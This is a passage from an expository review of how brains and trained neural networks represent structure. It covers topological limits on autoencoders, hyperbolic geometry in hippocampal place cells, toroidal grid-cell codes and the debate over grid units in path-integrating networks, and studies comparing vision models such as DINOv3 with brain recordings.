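Kvalheim and Sontag proved limits that apply to every continuous encoder and decoder, however large the network. If the latent layer has fewer coordinates than the manifold's intrinsic dimension, the largest reconstruction error in every region of the manifold, however small, exceeds a positive minimum that depends only on the region.

Reconstruction can be much better when the two dimensions are equal. On a closed manifold, such as a circle or a sphere, the largest error still cannot fall below a fixed minimum. But reconstruction can be perfect outside an arbitrarily small region, so the average error can also be arbitrarily small. An autoencoder can therefore do well on average and still fail badly on a few inputs.

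In one example, a network coded position on a circle as a single number and was also trained to follow a simple motion around the circle. The code was one-to-one on all but about 1.6 degrees of the circle. This break happened to fall near a point where the true motion stops, but the network's version of the motion did not stop there. A break can therefore distort how a system predicts movement as well as how it represents position.

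For some shapes, a code with a break can still track movement indefinitely. On a circle, the encoder needs a break to choose the starting number, but the code can then count past 360 degrees without jumping if the decoder treats 370 as 10. Kvalheim and Sontag proved that this works for any closed manifold that flat space of the same dimension can wrap around smoothly and evenly. A circle and a torus meet this condition, but the surface of a sphere does not.

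### Layers that glue points together

An autoencoder has to keep every point separate, whereas a classifier should give many different inputs the same answer. If one class of points fills a disc and the other fills a ring around it, a network that only stretches and bends the plane leaves the ring surrounding the disc, so no straight line can separate the two classes.

A network can separate a disc from the ring around it in two ways. It can merge points, for example by computing only each point's distance from the centre, which gives all points on a circle around the centre the same value. Or it can keep all points distinct and add a third coordinate that raises the ring above the disc, so that a flat plane can pass between them.

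To classify perfectly, a network must not map points from different classes to the same output. Hajij and Istvan (2020), in *A Topological Framework for Deep Learning*, proved that a continuous function can always separate classes that are closed sets with no points in common. But a network whose first layer has fewer units than the input has coordinates cannot classify some datasets perfectly, because a linear map to fewer dimensions ignores at least one direction. In the example of the disc and the ring, moving from the centre in that direction leads from one class to the other without changing the layer's output, so no later layer can recover the difference. They also trained a network on two linked tori and reported that it needed layers with more than three dimensions to separate them.

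Beshkov and Einevoll (2024), in *A rank decomposition for the topological classification of neural representations*, studied how ReLU layers merge points. A different set of units is active in each region of the input space, and within a region the network is an affine map. The *rank* of this map is the number of independent directions it preserves. If the rank is lower than the number of coordinates needed to describe a shape, the map can merge points and change the shape's topology.

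A low rank does not always change the topology. Collapsing one arc of a circle to a point leaves a loop, but collapsing two separate arcs to the same point leaves a figure of eight. A high rank in every region does not rule out a change either, since the map could fold two regions onto each other.

In experiments with random weights, narrow layers usually had low-rank regions and wide layers usually did not. The balance of excitation and inhibition also mattered when each input unit's connections were either all excitatory or all inhibitory, as is roughly true of neurons. In strongly excitatory networks, no region had a rank low enough to change the topology. In strongly inhibitory networks every region did, and in balanced networks only some did.

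Beshkov and Einevoll then trained a network to recognise handwritten digits. Before training, the rank around a typical digit was about half the width of the layer, or roughly 50 in the last hidden layer. After training it was close to 7, and published estimates of the digits' intrinsic dimension run from 7 to 13. Since a manifold can need up to twice as many coordinates as its intrinsic dimension, a rank of 7 was probably low enough to merge many points.

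The effect depended on the task. In another experiment, networks received 20 numbers and had to report the sum of their squares. Training reduced the number of active units when the answer was one of two or three levels, and increased it when the answer could vary continuously. Two systems with the same inputs may therefore form representations with different topologies if one has to sort the inputs into categories and the other has to compute a continuous value from them.

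### Trees and hyperbolic space

A code can have the right topology and still represent distances poorly. In a tree, for example, the number of nodes grows exponentially with distance from the root. If every node has two children, there are about a million nodes 20 links from the root. The volume of a ball in *d*-dimensional Euclidean space grows only as its radius to the power *d*, so a space with few dimensions soon has too little room to keep the nodes at the right distances from each other.

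The *distortion* of an embedding measures the damage. It is D if, after suitable rescaling, no distance shrinks and none grows by more than a factor of D. The million outermost nodes are at least two links apart, so balls of radius 1 around them do not overlap. These balls must all fit within a radius of 20D + 1, which gives

2²⁰ ≤ (20D + 1)ᵈ.

D must be at least 51 in a plane and at least 5 in three dimensions. In five or more dimensions, this argument gives no useful limit. Jean Bourgain proved in 1986 that some distortion remains in Euclidean space of any dimension, but it grows slowly, as the square root of the logarithm of the tree's depth.

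Hyperbolic space has more room than flat space because a circle's circumference grows exponentially with its radius *r*. In a hyperbolic plane with curvature −1, the circumference is 2π sinh(*r*). Suppose three branches of length 5 leave a node of a tree at equal angles. The path along the tree from one tip to another goes through the node and has a length of 10. In a flat plane, the tips are only 8.66 apart in a straight line, while in the hyperbolic plane they are 9.71 apart. If we double the length of the branches, the flat distance is still 13% shorter than the path along the tree, but the hyperbolic distance is only 1.4% shorter. Rik Sarkar proved in 2011 that any finite tree fits in a hyperbolic plane with a distortion as close to 1 as we like, provided the tree's links are long enough.

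A hyperbolic embedding requires high numerical precision, as the polynomial code in retrieval did. A common way to store a hyperbolic plane is to map it to a disc of radius 1. A point at a hyperbolic distance of 50 from the centre is then about 4 × 10⁻²² from the edge, too close for ordinary 64-bit coordinates to separate the two.

### Hyperbolic geometry in the hippocampus

In *Hippocampal spatial representations exhibit a hyperbolic geometry that expands with experience*, Zhang, Rich and colleagues (2022) argue that rats represent space with a hyperbolic geometry. They studied place cells in CA1, part of the hippocampus. Each cell fires when the rat is in certain regions, called place fields. There are many small fields and few large ones, and linking each large field to the smaller ones inside it gives roughly a tree.

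To test the idea, they measured the correlation between the activity of every pair of cells. They linked the most strongly correlated pairs, then gradually added weaker links, counting the holes in the network at each stage. The counts form *Betti curves*, which depend only on the rank order of the correlations. *Clique topology reveals intrinsic geometric structure in neural correlations* (2015) had used this method to show that the correlations among 88 place cells were far from random and consistent with distances in a geometric space.

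Zhang and colleagues compared the curves from their recordings with curves from points sampled in different spaces. Three-dimensional hyperbolic space fitted recordings from long tracks, short tracks and square boxes, while three-dimensional Euclidean space did not. We would expect three dimensions from the tree of fields, two for location and one for field size. The radius of the fitted space grew with the logarithm of the time the rat had spent exploring.

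The fit is suggestive, but other structures might produce similar curves. In *Integral Betti signatures of brain, climate and financial networks*, Caputi, Pidnebesna and Hlinka (2025) found that Betti curves can distinguish hyperbolic, flat and spherical arrangements of points. But in an earlier version, *Integral Betti signature confirms the hyperbolic geometry of brain, climate, and financial networks* (2024), they warned that an apparently hyperbolic result "can also be an artefact due to small data rank". This can happen when a few shared signals account for most of the correlations.

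Zhang and colleagues' main control does not exclude this possibility. When they shifted the cells' spike trains in time, the hyperbolic fit disappeared, but the shifts would remove correlations caused by a few shared signals as well as those caused by a tree of place fields. A more direct test would simulate cells that share a few signals but have no such tree, and check whether their Betti curves fit hyperbolic space equally well.

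Wu, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperbolic Neural Population Geometry Benefits Computation*, offer a theory of where the geometry might come from. They use a standard test of how tree-like a set of distances is. Any four points can be divided into two pairs in three ways, and for each way the test adds the distances within the two pairs. In a tree, the two largest of the three sums are always equal, and in a hyperbolic space they never differ by more than a fixed amount. For the corners of a flat square with side L, the two largest sums are 2.83L and 2L, so their difference grows in proportion to L, without limit.

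They proved that if the widths of place fields follow an exponential distribution, the distances between the population's responses to different places pass a relaxed, statistical version of this test. The proof assumes one field per cell, but the cells that Zhang and colleagues plotted from one rat on the 48-metre track had about four each. It also bases distance on the logarithm of the overlap between two responses. Wu and colleagues found that artificial networks with a hyperbolic memory did better than ordinary ones, especially when their hidden layers had few dimensions. This agrees with the results on distortion and suggests that a brain area with many thousands of neurons would gain less, unless something else keeps the dimension of its activity low.

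### Which distances topology leaves free

If a code is continuous and lossless, its topology must match that of the quantity it represents. This fixes the number of pieces and holes in the code and the minimum number of coordinates it needs, but distances within it can still vary enormously. For example, a hyperbolic plane and a flat plane have the same topology, so a requirement to keep every location separate could not favour one over the other.

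For example, suppose that one system represents direction as (cos θ, sin θ), and another adds the coordinates 3 cos 2θ and 3 sin 2θ. Both codes are loops that never cross themselves, so we can recover the angle from either. Opposite directions are 2 apart in both codes, but directions at right angles are 1.41 apart in the first and 6.16 apart in the second. Linear CKA between the codes is 0.11. Yet if we sample directions every 10 degrees, each has the same two nearest neighbours in both codes. Two systems could therefore have the same adjacent directions but differ in almost every larger distance.

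Place cells show a similar combination of fixed order and flexible distance. *Reconceiving the hippocampal map as a topological template* describes experiments in which the shape of a rat's route changed dramatically, but the place fields kept their order along it and the connections between them. The fields stretched with the route, and the paper proposes that stretching by two centimetres or by twenty makes little difference to the hippocampus.

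## Rings, tori and grid cells in navigation

The best-known claim that brains and trained networks converge comes from navigation. The task is path integration, which means tracking direction or position by adding up one's own movements. Researchers can compare brains and networks by the shape of their population activity and by the tuning of single cells. Path integration explains much less about the tuning than about the shape.

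### A ring for heading

Any accurate continuous code for heading must contain a loop, so the activity of head-direction cells is expected to form a ring. The mechanism that keeps the activity on the ring and moves it around is more interesting.

In the 1990s, theorists proposed a circuit with three populations of neurons. The first represents heading as a bump of activity among cells imagined in a circle. The other two also represent heading, but one is most active during left turns and the other during right turns. Each cell in these two populations connects back to heading cells slightly further round in the direction of the turn, so a right turn pushes the bump to the right. Circuits like this are called continuous attractor networks because their connections confine activity to a continuous set of stable patterns. In *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, Dorrell and Whittington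 (2026) regard the fruit fly's brain as the most beautiful experimental confirmation of this theory.

In mammals, recordings of a few dozen head-direction cells were enough to reveal the ring. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* also found the ring in mice during slow-wave sleep, when the animal's real heading is not changing.

### Why a grid module forms a torus

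Grid cells are in the medial entorhinal cortex, which provides input to the hippocampus. Each one fires at many places, which form a hexagonal lattice across the floor. The cells belong to modules. Within a module, the lattices have the same spacing and orientation and differ only by a shift. Spacing varies between modules.

Suppose a grid-cell module has a spacing of 50 cm. If a rat walks 50 cm along one axis of the lattice, every cell in the module returns to its earlier firing rate. The same happens along a second axis at 60 degrees to the first. The module's activity therefore depends only on where the rat is within a rhombus-shaped tile. Leaving the tile on one side is equivalent to entering it on the opposite side, so the module's activity patterns form a torus, the surface made by gluing together the opposite sides of a rhombus.

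The ring reflects the circular shape of head direction, the variable being represented. A flat sheet of activity could represent position on a floor, so the torus comes from the particular way grid cells encode position.

A repeating code can represent more positions with the same number of cells. If each of 12 cells stands for one step along a track, they cover 12 positions. If they instead form one module of five cells and another of seven, each repeating along the track, the combination of active cells repeats only after 35 steps. Updating is also simple, because a step to the right always moves the activity to the next cell in each module. An arbitrary on-off code could give 12 cells 4,096 patterns, but the network would have to learn separately which pattern follows each one.

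### Recording the torus in rats

In *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022) recorded 7,671 units, each presumed to be one neuron, in three rats. They identified six grid modules and analysed 65 to 149 cells from each, leaving out cells also tuned to direction.

At any moment, a module's activity is a point in a space with one axis per cell. The researchers reduced this space to its six main directions and applied *persistent cohomology*, a method for counting holes in a cloud of points. The method replaces each point with a ball and enlarges all the balls together. Holes caused by noise soon close, while real ones stay open over a wide range of ball sizes. A torus has one connected piece, two separate loops and one enclosed cavity. All six modules had these four features, and each feature lasted longer than any in 1,000 versions of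 the data with shifted spike times.

The torus persisted when the rats ran on a track shaped like a wagon wheel, even though the track distorted the hexagonal lattices. Cells also kept roughly the same positions on the torus, shifting by 31.5 degrees on average between the open arena and the track, compared with 135.8 degrees when the researchers shuffled the cells. In five of the six modules, the cells' spikes in the open arena carried more information about position on the torus than about position on the floor.

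Five modules kept the torus during rapid-eye-movement sleep, and four during slow-wave sleep. In one module that seemed to lose it, the torus reappeared when the researchers analysed only the 69 cells that tended to fire in bursts. Gardner and colleagues argue that a torus this stable must come from connections within the network, because the relationships between cells driven only by the hippocampus should change when hippocampal activity changes. The study of sleeping mice supports this, since it also found a two-dimensional torus in head-fixed mice that could only run forwards or backwards on a wheel.

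Connections between neurons may not fully explain the torus. Di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025), in *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology*, found that rhythmic activity is key to making the torus appear in the data, although shifting spikes by about 100 milliseconds made little difference.

### Grid-like units in trained networks

In 2018, two groups reported grid-like units in networks trained on navigation. Cueva and Wei trained recurrent networks to turn a sequence of velocities into *x* and *y* coordinates. Some units developed grids, often square ones, and others developed stripes. Banino and colleagues trained a larger system whose grids looked more hexagonal.

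*A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2023) found that the second group's units scored no higher for hexagonal symmetry than smoothed random noise. When the simulated animal walked beyond the training arena, that network's activity usually froze at the values it had at the boundary.

Sorscher and colleagues, who had published a first version of their theory in 2019, trained networks to output the activity of simulated place cells. They varied the shape of these targets and whether the hidden units could have negative activity. Three quite different architectures, including one that did not path-integrate, gave the same results.

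| Target for each simulated place cell | Negative values allowed? | Pattern in the hidden units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A broad bump | Yes | Square grids |
| A bump with a ring of inhibition around it | Yes | Irregular patches |
| A bump with a ring of inhibition around it | No | Hexagonal grids |

The feedforward architecture restricted negative values in the connections rather than in the activity. The recurrent networks' grids became more hexagonal because their activity could not be negative, while mild weight decay helped these networks keep track of position outside the training arena.

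The stable patterns of activity in a trained network had the same four topological features as those in Gardner and colleagues' rats. The match was only approximate, because when the simulated animal moved by one grid spacing, the combined activity of all 4,096 units did not quite return to its starting point. Many of the units had irregular patterns. The activity of the best grid units came much closer to returning.

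### Why non-negative activity favours hexagons

Waves of one particular length, running in any direction, best reproduce a target with an inhibitory surround. Many combinations of these waves are equally accurate, so accuracy alone does not determine whether the pattern is made of stripes, squares or hexagons. Sorscher and colleagues proved that a penalty on negative activity favours three waves whose directions form an equilateral triangle, which add up to a hexagonal grid.

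We can see why by giving three patterns the same variance and adding just enough constant activity to stop each from going below zero.

| Pattern | Waves | Lowest value before the addition | Mean squared activity after it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stripes | One | −1.41 | 3.0 |
| Square grid | Two, at 90 degrees | −2.00 | 5.0 |
| Hexagonal grid | Three, 60 degrees apart | −1.22 | 2.5 |

Three waves can all peak at the same place, but they cannot all reach their lowest point together. The hexagonal pattern therefore has tall peaks and shallow troughs, so it needs the least added to keep activity from going negative. If activity could be negative, nothing would need to be added and none of the three patterns would have an advantage.

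### Eleven thousand networks

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, argued that these grids came from the researchers' choice of target rather than from path integration. They trained more than 11,000 networks with different architectures, activation functions, training methods and targets, concentrating on settings close to those that had already produced grids. Most networks learned to locate the simulated animal to within 10 cm, but few developed anything like a grid cell, even though a single unit passing the threshold was enough for a network to count as possibly having grid cells.

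Lattices appeared only when the target was a bump with an inhibitory surround, and usually only with one specific version of it. They did not appear when the target was a pair of coordinates, a distance and angle, or a simple bump. The earlier papers described the target as the difference of two equally tall Gaussian curves, but their code used a differently scaled function, and networks trained on the function described in the papers did not form grids. In a dense search of similar targets, only one of 1,086 runs produced grids as good as those from the original code, and two runs that differed from it only in their random seed did not.

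Real place cells vary in the size and number of their firing fields. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained networks on targets with this variety, the networks tracked position just as accurately but formed no grid cells. In networks that did form grid cells, the width of the targets determined the grid spacing, and almost all learned only one grid module.

Sorscher and colleagues replied in a separate paper, and Schaeffer's group published two further responses. One of these, *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023), again disputed the claim that grid cells arise generically from training on path integration. In their review, Dorrell and Whittington consider the need for finely tuned settings interesting but not enough to refute the theory, since the brain could use those settings. They consider the inhibitory surround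 a more serious problem, because the theory depends on it and a simple bump fits real place cells better.

That seems right. It also narrows the dispute, because Sorscher and colleagues' theory predicts hexagons only for certain targets and non-negative activity. Both sides therefore have reason to doubt that path integration alone is enough to produce grids. They disagree about how natural the additional conditions are and how reliably they work. Most of the networks that Schaeffer and colleagues trained inside the range allowed by the theory still failed to form grids.

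An earlier study found that linear predictions of mouse entorhinal cell activity were almost as accurate when based on networks of this kind as when based on other mice. This puzzled Schaeffer and colleagues because the networks had few grid cells and only one module. Across several architectures, networks whose activity spread over more dimensions had higher prediction scores, so some of the apparent match may come from giving the linear fit more dimensions to use. Schaeffer and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, but Braun and colleagues' experiments on linear networks also support this explanation.

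### Codes that movement updates consistently

Another approach is to state the constraints explicitly and derive the best code, without giving the network any place cells to imitate. Dorrell, Latham and colleagues (2022), in *Actionable Neural Representations*, required each movement to have the same effect on the representation wherever the animal is. If g(x) is the activity at position x, then

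g(x + Δ) = T(Δ) g(x),

where the matrix T depends on the movement Δ but not on x. For heading, two units with activities cos θ and sin θ meet this condition, and T is an ordinary rotation matrix.

This condition alone does not produce grids. A code that stores the coordinate, g(x) = (x, 1), also satisfies it, because the matrix with rows (1, Δ) and (0, 1) turns (x, 1) into (x + Δ, 1). But its activity would grow without limit as the animal walked farther from the origin. Dorrell and colleagues rule out such codes by modeling the floor as part of a very large torus. The remaining codes are sums of waves, and *N* neurons can represent fewer than *N*/2 different waves.

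They then looked for the code that best separates different positions when activity has to be non-negative and limited. Each neuron has to combine several related waves to keep its activity from going negative without adding a large constant. Because the number of waves is limited, neurons have to share them. They can do this if their patterns are shifted copies of each other, since shifting a pattern does not change which waves it contains. This explains why all the grids in a module have the same spacing and orientation.

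The best wavelengths are short enough that the waves vary within the area the animal uses, but long enough to distinguish distant places. A hexagonal lattice fits the most waves into that range. Several modules appear because the population does best when their wavelengths are not in simple ratios such as 3 to 2, which would make the combined pattern repeat sooner.

The theory also predicts that neighbouring modules differ in orientation by about 3 to 8 degrees, and a rough comparison with published recordings supported this. In three dimensions, it wrongly predicts a regular lattice, whereas recordings from bats and rats found irregularly arranged firing fields.

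### Why single neurons line up with variables

The same two constraints can also explain why a neuron responds to one variable rather than a mixture. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues, 2022) proved this for linear codes of independent variables. For example, if two variables each vary uniformly between −1 and 1, and each neuron codes one of them, each neuron needs a constant of 1 added to stay non-negative. If the code is rotated so that the neurons respond to 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂ and 0.6e₁ + 0.8e₂, the lowest value of each is −1.4, so each needs 1.4 added. This raises the pair's mean squared activity from 2.67 to 4.59.

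RSA gives the same result for both codes, because one is a rotation of the other. Limiting energy alone would not favour either code, since rotation leaves the total variance unchanged. Whittington and colleagues found that units in small trained networks specialised only when the networks were subject to non-negativity, a penalty on activity and a penalty on weights. Removing any one of these gave mixed units.

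Specialisation also depends on which combinations of values occur. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, proved that neurons in these linear models should separate variables if every combination of their extreme values occurs. If two variables are never extreme together, so that their absolute values add up to at most 1, a code rotated by 45 degrees needs only 0.71 added to each neuron's activity, and mixing the variables is more efficient than separating them. This could explain why grid cells shift towards rewards in some experiments but not in others. If rewards occur only in certain places, some combinations of place and reward are missing.

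Non-negativity therefore removes the freedom to rotate the units, which remained even in Braun and colleagues' task-specific solutions. In *Convex Efficient Coding*, Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026) proved that if activity cannot be negative and the neurons' tuning curves differ enough, the similarity matrix determines the tuning curves. Under those conditions, two systems with the same similarity matrix would also match neuron by neuron. But the proof requires identical matrices, and those computed from brain recordings match only approximately.

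Other constraints may determine which neuron has which role. Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, point out that swapping two neurons changes nothing in a standard network but can matter in a brain, where long connections use space and energy. This favors placing neurons with similar tuning close together.

### What path integration alone predicts

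Accurate path integration with a continuous code is enough to predict that a system will represent heading on a ring. For position on a floor, it predicts only that the system can distinguish places and update its estimate after each movement. It does not predict a torus, a hexagonal lattice or several modules, since thousands of networks path-integrate without grid cells.

Path integration contributes something specific once other constraints are in place. Dorrell and Whittington compared the best codes for position when neurons are few and their activity is non-negative and limited.

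| | Objective that rewards linear readout | Objective that allows nonlinear readout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without path integration | Place cells with one field each | Place cells with several scattered fields |
| With path integration | One grid module | Several grid modules |

The linear objective keeps rewarding the code for moving positions apart even when they are already easy to distinguish, whereas the nonlinear one stops, leaving more capacity for separating positions that are easy to confuse. With more neurons than positions, single-field place cells are best in all four cases, so grid cells depend on a limited number of neurons as well as on the task.

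Other models can produce hexagonal grids without path integration, but these grids fall into two groups rotated by 30 degrees from each other. Adding path integration aligns them. The alignment of grids within a module is therefore the best evidence from the cells' tuning that they serve path integration. Animal experiments also support this conclusion. In mice, removing a type of glutamate receptor from the region containing grid cells disrupted those cells but left other spatial cells intact, and it impaired path integration. Sorscher and colleagues are more cautious about the experimental evidence because grid cells are hard to isolate from the rest of the entorhinal cortex.

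A reviewer of *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* for the journal eLife objected that models of this kind serve two purposes that are easily confused. They can test what grid cells are for when the biological constraints are already known, or reveal which constraints matter when the cells' function is already known. A researcher who adjusts both the assumed function and the constraints until grids appear can't learn either from the model. The criticism applies strongly to the early trained networks, but less to the alignment result, which several models with different constraints have reproduced.

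Networks that form grid cells may not use them as the brain does. In the brain, some grid cells are also tuned to the direction of movement, and their estimated connections fit a two-dimensional version of the circuit that moves the head-direction bump. In standard recurrent networks, however, two groups found that units with striped patterns seem to do the path integration, and that the networks can still track position without their grid cells. Chu and colleagues (2025) explained that these networks split the problem into two one-dimensional ones, solve each with a ring, and build the grid from the results because the training target rewards a grid pattern.

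## What anatomy, model size and training data contribute to brain-like vision

The effects of task and architecture are hard to separate in vision, as they are in navigation, and the 2014 comparison of networks with monkey recordings could not separate them. Later studies have varied one factor at a time. One of the clearest results comes from narrowing a single layer to imitate the optic nerve.

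### A bottleneck like the optic nerve

A visual neuron's *receptive field* is the pattern of light that most affects its activity. The retina sends its output to the brain through ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. Many of these cells have centre-surround fields, where light in a small spot excites the cell and light around the spot inhibits it, or the reverse. Most neurons in V1 respond instead to edges of a particular orientation. Earlier theories could explain each type as an efficient code for images, but they had to assume that efficiency meant reducing different things in the two places, such as the number of connections in the retina and the amount of activity in V1.

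Lindsey, Ocko and colleagues (2019), in *A Unified Theory of Early Visual Representations from Retina to Cortex*, obtained both types from a single network. They trained it to sort small greyscale photographs into ten classes. Its first two layers represented the retina and the later ones visual cortex. Each convolutional filter's outputs formed one channel. Most layers had 32 channels, but the researchers varied the number in the retina's output layer, using 32, 4, 2 or 1.

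When the model retina's output had 32 channels, its units mostly had oriented receptive fields. With four or fewer channels, they had centre-surround fields, and oriented fields appeared one layer later, at the start of the model's cortex. Units there took input mainly from centre-surround units lined up along their preferred edge, as David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had proposed for real V1. A bottleneck may favour centre-surround fields because a single filter for vertical edges would miss horizontal ones, while a centre-surround filter responds to edges of every orientation and leaves the next layer to distinguish them.

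A network with fewer channels has fewer kinds of cell as well as fewer cells. To separate these effects, Lindsey and colleagues let every unit in a four-channel retina learn its own filter. Centre-surround receptive fields still appeared, so the number of cells was the important limit. The cells also fell into two groups that responded most to either light or dark centres, like the ON and OFF cells of a real retina. They also tested a version with a second narrow layer representing the thalamus, which relays signals from the eye to the cortex. Both narrow layers developed centre-surround fields, and oriented fields appeared only where the network widened again.

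The task and images were the same, so these differences came from the architecture. Other models produce centre-surround cells from noise and a penalty on activity, so this does not prove that the optic nerve explains them in animals. However, when Lindsey and colleagues added noise and an activity penalty to their network without a bottleneck, its receptive fields stayed oriented.

Harris, Mihai and Hare (2020), in *Anatomically Constrained ResNets Exhibit Opponent Receptive Fields; so What?*, put a similar bottleneck into ResNet-50, a much deeper network, and trained it on ImageNet. Some of the retina-like properties appeared again, although the units responded to colour differently from those in simpler models. Even a tight bottleneck hardly changed the network's accuracy, so the architecture determined properties of the representation that the task had not fixed.

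### More cortex, simpler retina

Lindsey and colleagues also varied the depth of the model's cortex, from zero to four convolutional layers. When the retina had a bottleneck, its responses became more linear as the cortex became deeper. In the deepest networks with a single-channel retina, a linear function of the image explained about 90% of the variance in the retina's output.

The retina in these networks has few units, so preserving more of the image leaves less capacity to begin separating the classes. The retina did more of the separating when the cortex behind it was shallow, and a linear classifier could then tell the classes apart better from its output. It preserved more of the image when a deep cortex could separate the classes later. Without a bottleneck, the retina's responses did not become steadily more linear as the cortex deepened, so the effect of cortical depth depended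 on the width of an earlier layer.

This could explain a difference between mice and primates. The most common type of ganglion cell in the mouse retina makes up 13% of the total and seems to detect predators overhead, a highly nonlinear computation. The most common type in primates responds almost linearly and makes up half of all ganglion cells, and more than 95% of those in the central retina. But mice and primates differ in much more than the size of their visual cortex, and both have linear and nonlinear cells. Lindsey and colleagues suggest recording complete populations of ganglion cells in several species as they respond to the same natural scenes.

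### Size, training and images in DINOv3

The retina experiment compared small networks with well-known types of cell. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) compared much larger models with recordings of human brain activity. They trained eight versions of DINOv3, a vision transformer that learns from images without labels. Five versions differed in size, from 21 million to 7 billion parameters, and learned from 1.7 billion images of the kind people take and post online. The other three each had 300 million parameters and learned from 10 million images, one from ordinary photographs, one from satellite pictures and one from microscope images of cells.

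For the brain data, eight people had each viewed about 10,000 natural scenes during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which shows where activity occurs. Four others had viewed 22,500 images during magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields and shows when activity occurs. Raugel and colleagues calculated three scores, all correlations. The table gives the largest model's results and the share of training it needed to reach half of each final score.

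| Score | What a high value means | Final value | Half reached after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Encoding | A linear map from the model predicts brain responses to new images | 0.09 | 2% of training |
| Spatial | Later layers best predict areas further from V1 | 0.40 | 4% |
| Temporal | Later layers best predict later responses | 0.96 | 0.7% |

The encoding score is an average over many voxels, including ones that respond weakly to images, and the best voxel reached 0.45. Before training, the average was 0.03, and the spatial and temporal scores were negative because the deepest layers of the random network best predicted early areas and fast responses. A transformer processes images in a fixed sequence of layers even before training, so the brain-like order came from training.

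Size had a smaller effect, at least on the encoding score.

| Parameters | Layers | Encoding score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 21 million | 12 | 0.096 |
| 86 million | 12 | 0.101 |
| 300 million | 24 | 0.105 |
| 1.1 billion | 32 | 0.107 |

A 52-fold increase in parameters raised the score by 11%, while training the largest model tripled its score. Size helped most in higher areas, including parts of prefrontal cortex. Larger transformers also have longer vectors, so the linear fit may account for some of the gain, as it may have for the grid-cell networks. The 7-billion-parameter model's score of 0.09 is lower than any in this table, which suggests the two analyses are not directly comparable.

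Training on any of the three kinds of image made the models more brain-like, but ordinary photographs did so most on every measure. This was true even in V1, where we might expect the basic statistics of any image to be enough. Raugel and colleagues suggest that photographs did best because they resemble what human brains have learned from. But the photographs also resemble the test images, so a model trained on satellite pictures may score lower simply because it represents unfamiliar scenes badly. Recording people's brain responses to satellite pictures would help separate these explanations.

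Raugel and colleagues conclude that model size, training and image type each matter and that they interact. Their design provides stronger evidence for the separate effects than for the interactions. The three models that differed in image type were all the same size, so the study could not test whether image type matters more for larger models.

The models matched V1 and V2 early in training and prefrontal areas much later. The farther an area was from V1, the longer it tended to take to reach half its final score (a correlation of 0.91). The areas matched late also tend to expand more between infancy and adulthood (0.88) and to contain less myelin, the insulation around nerve fibres (−0.85).

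This is only limited evidence about how children's brains develop. The correlations cover a small set of areas, and properties such as myelin and thickness tend to vary together across the cortex, so they are not independent evidence. All the recordings came from adults. Scans of children at different ages could show whether their brains acquire these representations in the same order.

### Dimensions that many networks share

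If training on photographs matters so much, networks with different designs might learn the same brain-like features from them. Chen and Bonner (2025) tested this in *Universal dimensions of visual representation* on more than 200,000 dimensions, which were the principal components of each layer's activity. Principal components are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activity varies along them. A component's *universality* was the median accuracy of predicting it from other networks by linear regression. Its *brain similarity* was the average accuracy of predicting it from eight people's fMRI responses.

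Most components were peculiar to one network and had little in common with the brain. A small number scored high on both measures.

| What differed among the networks | Networks | Correlation between universality and brain similarity | Correlation after controlling for component rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random starting weights | 20 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Architecture | 19 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Training task | 9 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
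| Random weights, no training | 20 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The last column matters because components with more variance tend to be both more universal and easier to predict. Controlling for rank roughly halved the correlations but did not remove them. The correlation alone could mislead, because it was highest in untrained networks (last row), even though their shared components were much less like the brain than those of trained networks. In deep layers, the shared components of trained networks grouped images by meaning, such as food, animals or sports, while those of untrained networks mostly reflected coarse patterns of light and dark.

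Chen and Bonner found very few brain-like components that were specific to certain networks. They infer that the details of architecture and task play a fairly minor role in making networks resemble the brain. This need not conflict with the retina experiment, where a brain-like feature appeared only in networks with a bottleneck. Chen and Bonner's method could not have detected a change in the shape of retinal receptive fields, because they discarded the spatial layout of each channel's activity before making their comparisons and used brain data from the cortex.

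The networks Chen and Bonner compared were all trained on natural images, and those within each set were trained on mostly the same ones. In a preliminary test, they found shared, brain-like dimensions even among networks trained on separate collections of objects, scenes, faces or places. Training networks on satellite and microscope images would be a harder test.

*Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (Mahner, Roth and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion by another method. The researchers computed similarity matrices for 162 models, split each matrix into 50 non-negative dimensions, and measured how often each dimension reappeared in other models. Models with more universal dimensions better predicted monkey IT cortex (a correlation of 0.74) and human judgements of which of three objects was the odd one out (0.76).

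Neither the number of parameters nor accuracy on ImageNet predicted how universal a model's dimensions were. Mahner and colleagues also found no significant effect of architecture or of training on a larger version of ImageNet. Task did matter in one comparison of 25 networks that had the same architecture and were trained on the same images. Networks trained to classify objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions, and those trained on two-dimensional tasks, such as removing noise, had the least universal ones.

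Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single design choice accounts for universality. This conclusion is reasonable, but some of their comparisons were too small to rule out sizeable effects. For example, among ten networks trained without labels, those that learned by contrasting images scored considerably higher than the others, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.065).

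The two studies disagree about how much the shared dimensions contribute to a network's geometry. Chen and Bonner could reduce a trained network to its five or ten most universal components without lowering its RSA score against the brain. Mahner and colleagues found almost no relationship between a dimension's universality and its contribution to a model's own similarity matrix. Both results can be true, because a dimension can shape a network's geometry without helping it match the brain. The studies also defined dimensions differently, and Mahner and colleagues examined only the layer just before each model's output.

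### When many models predict the brain equally well

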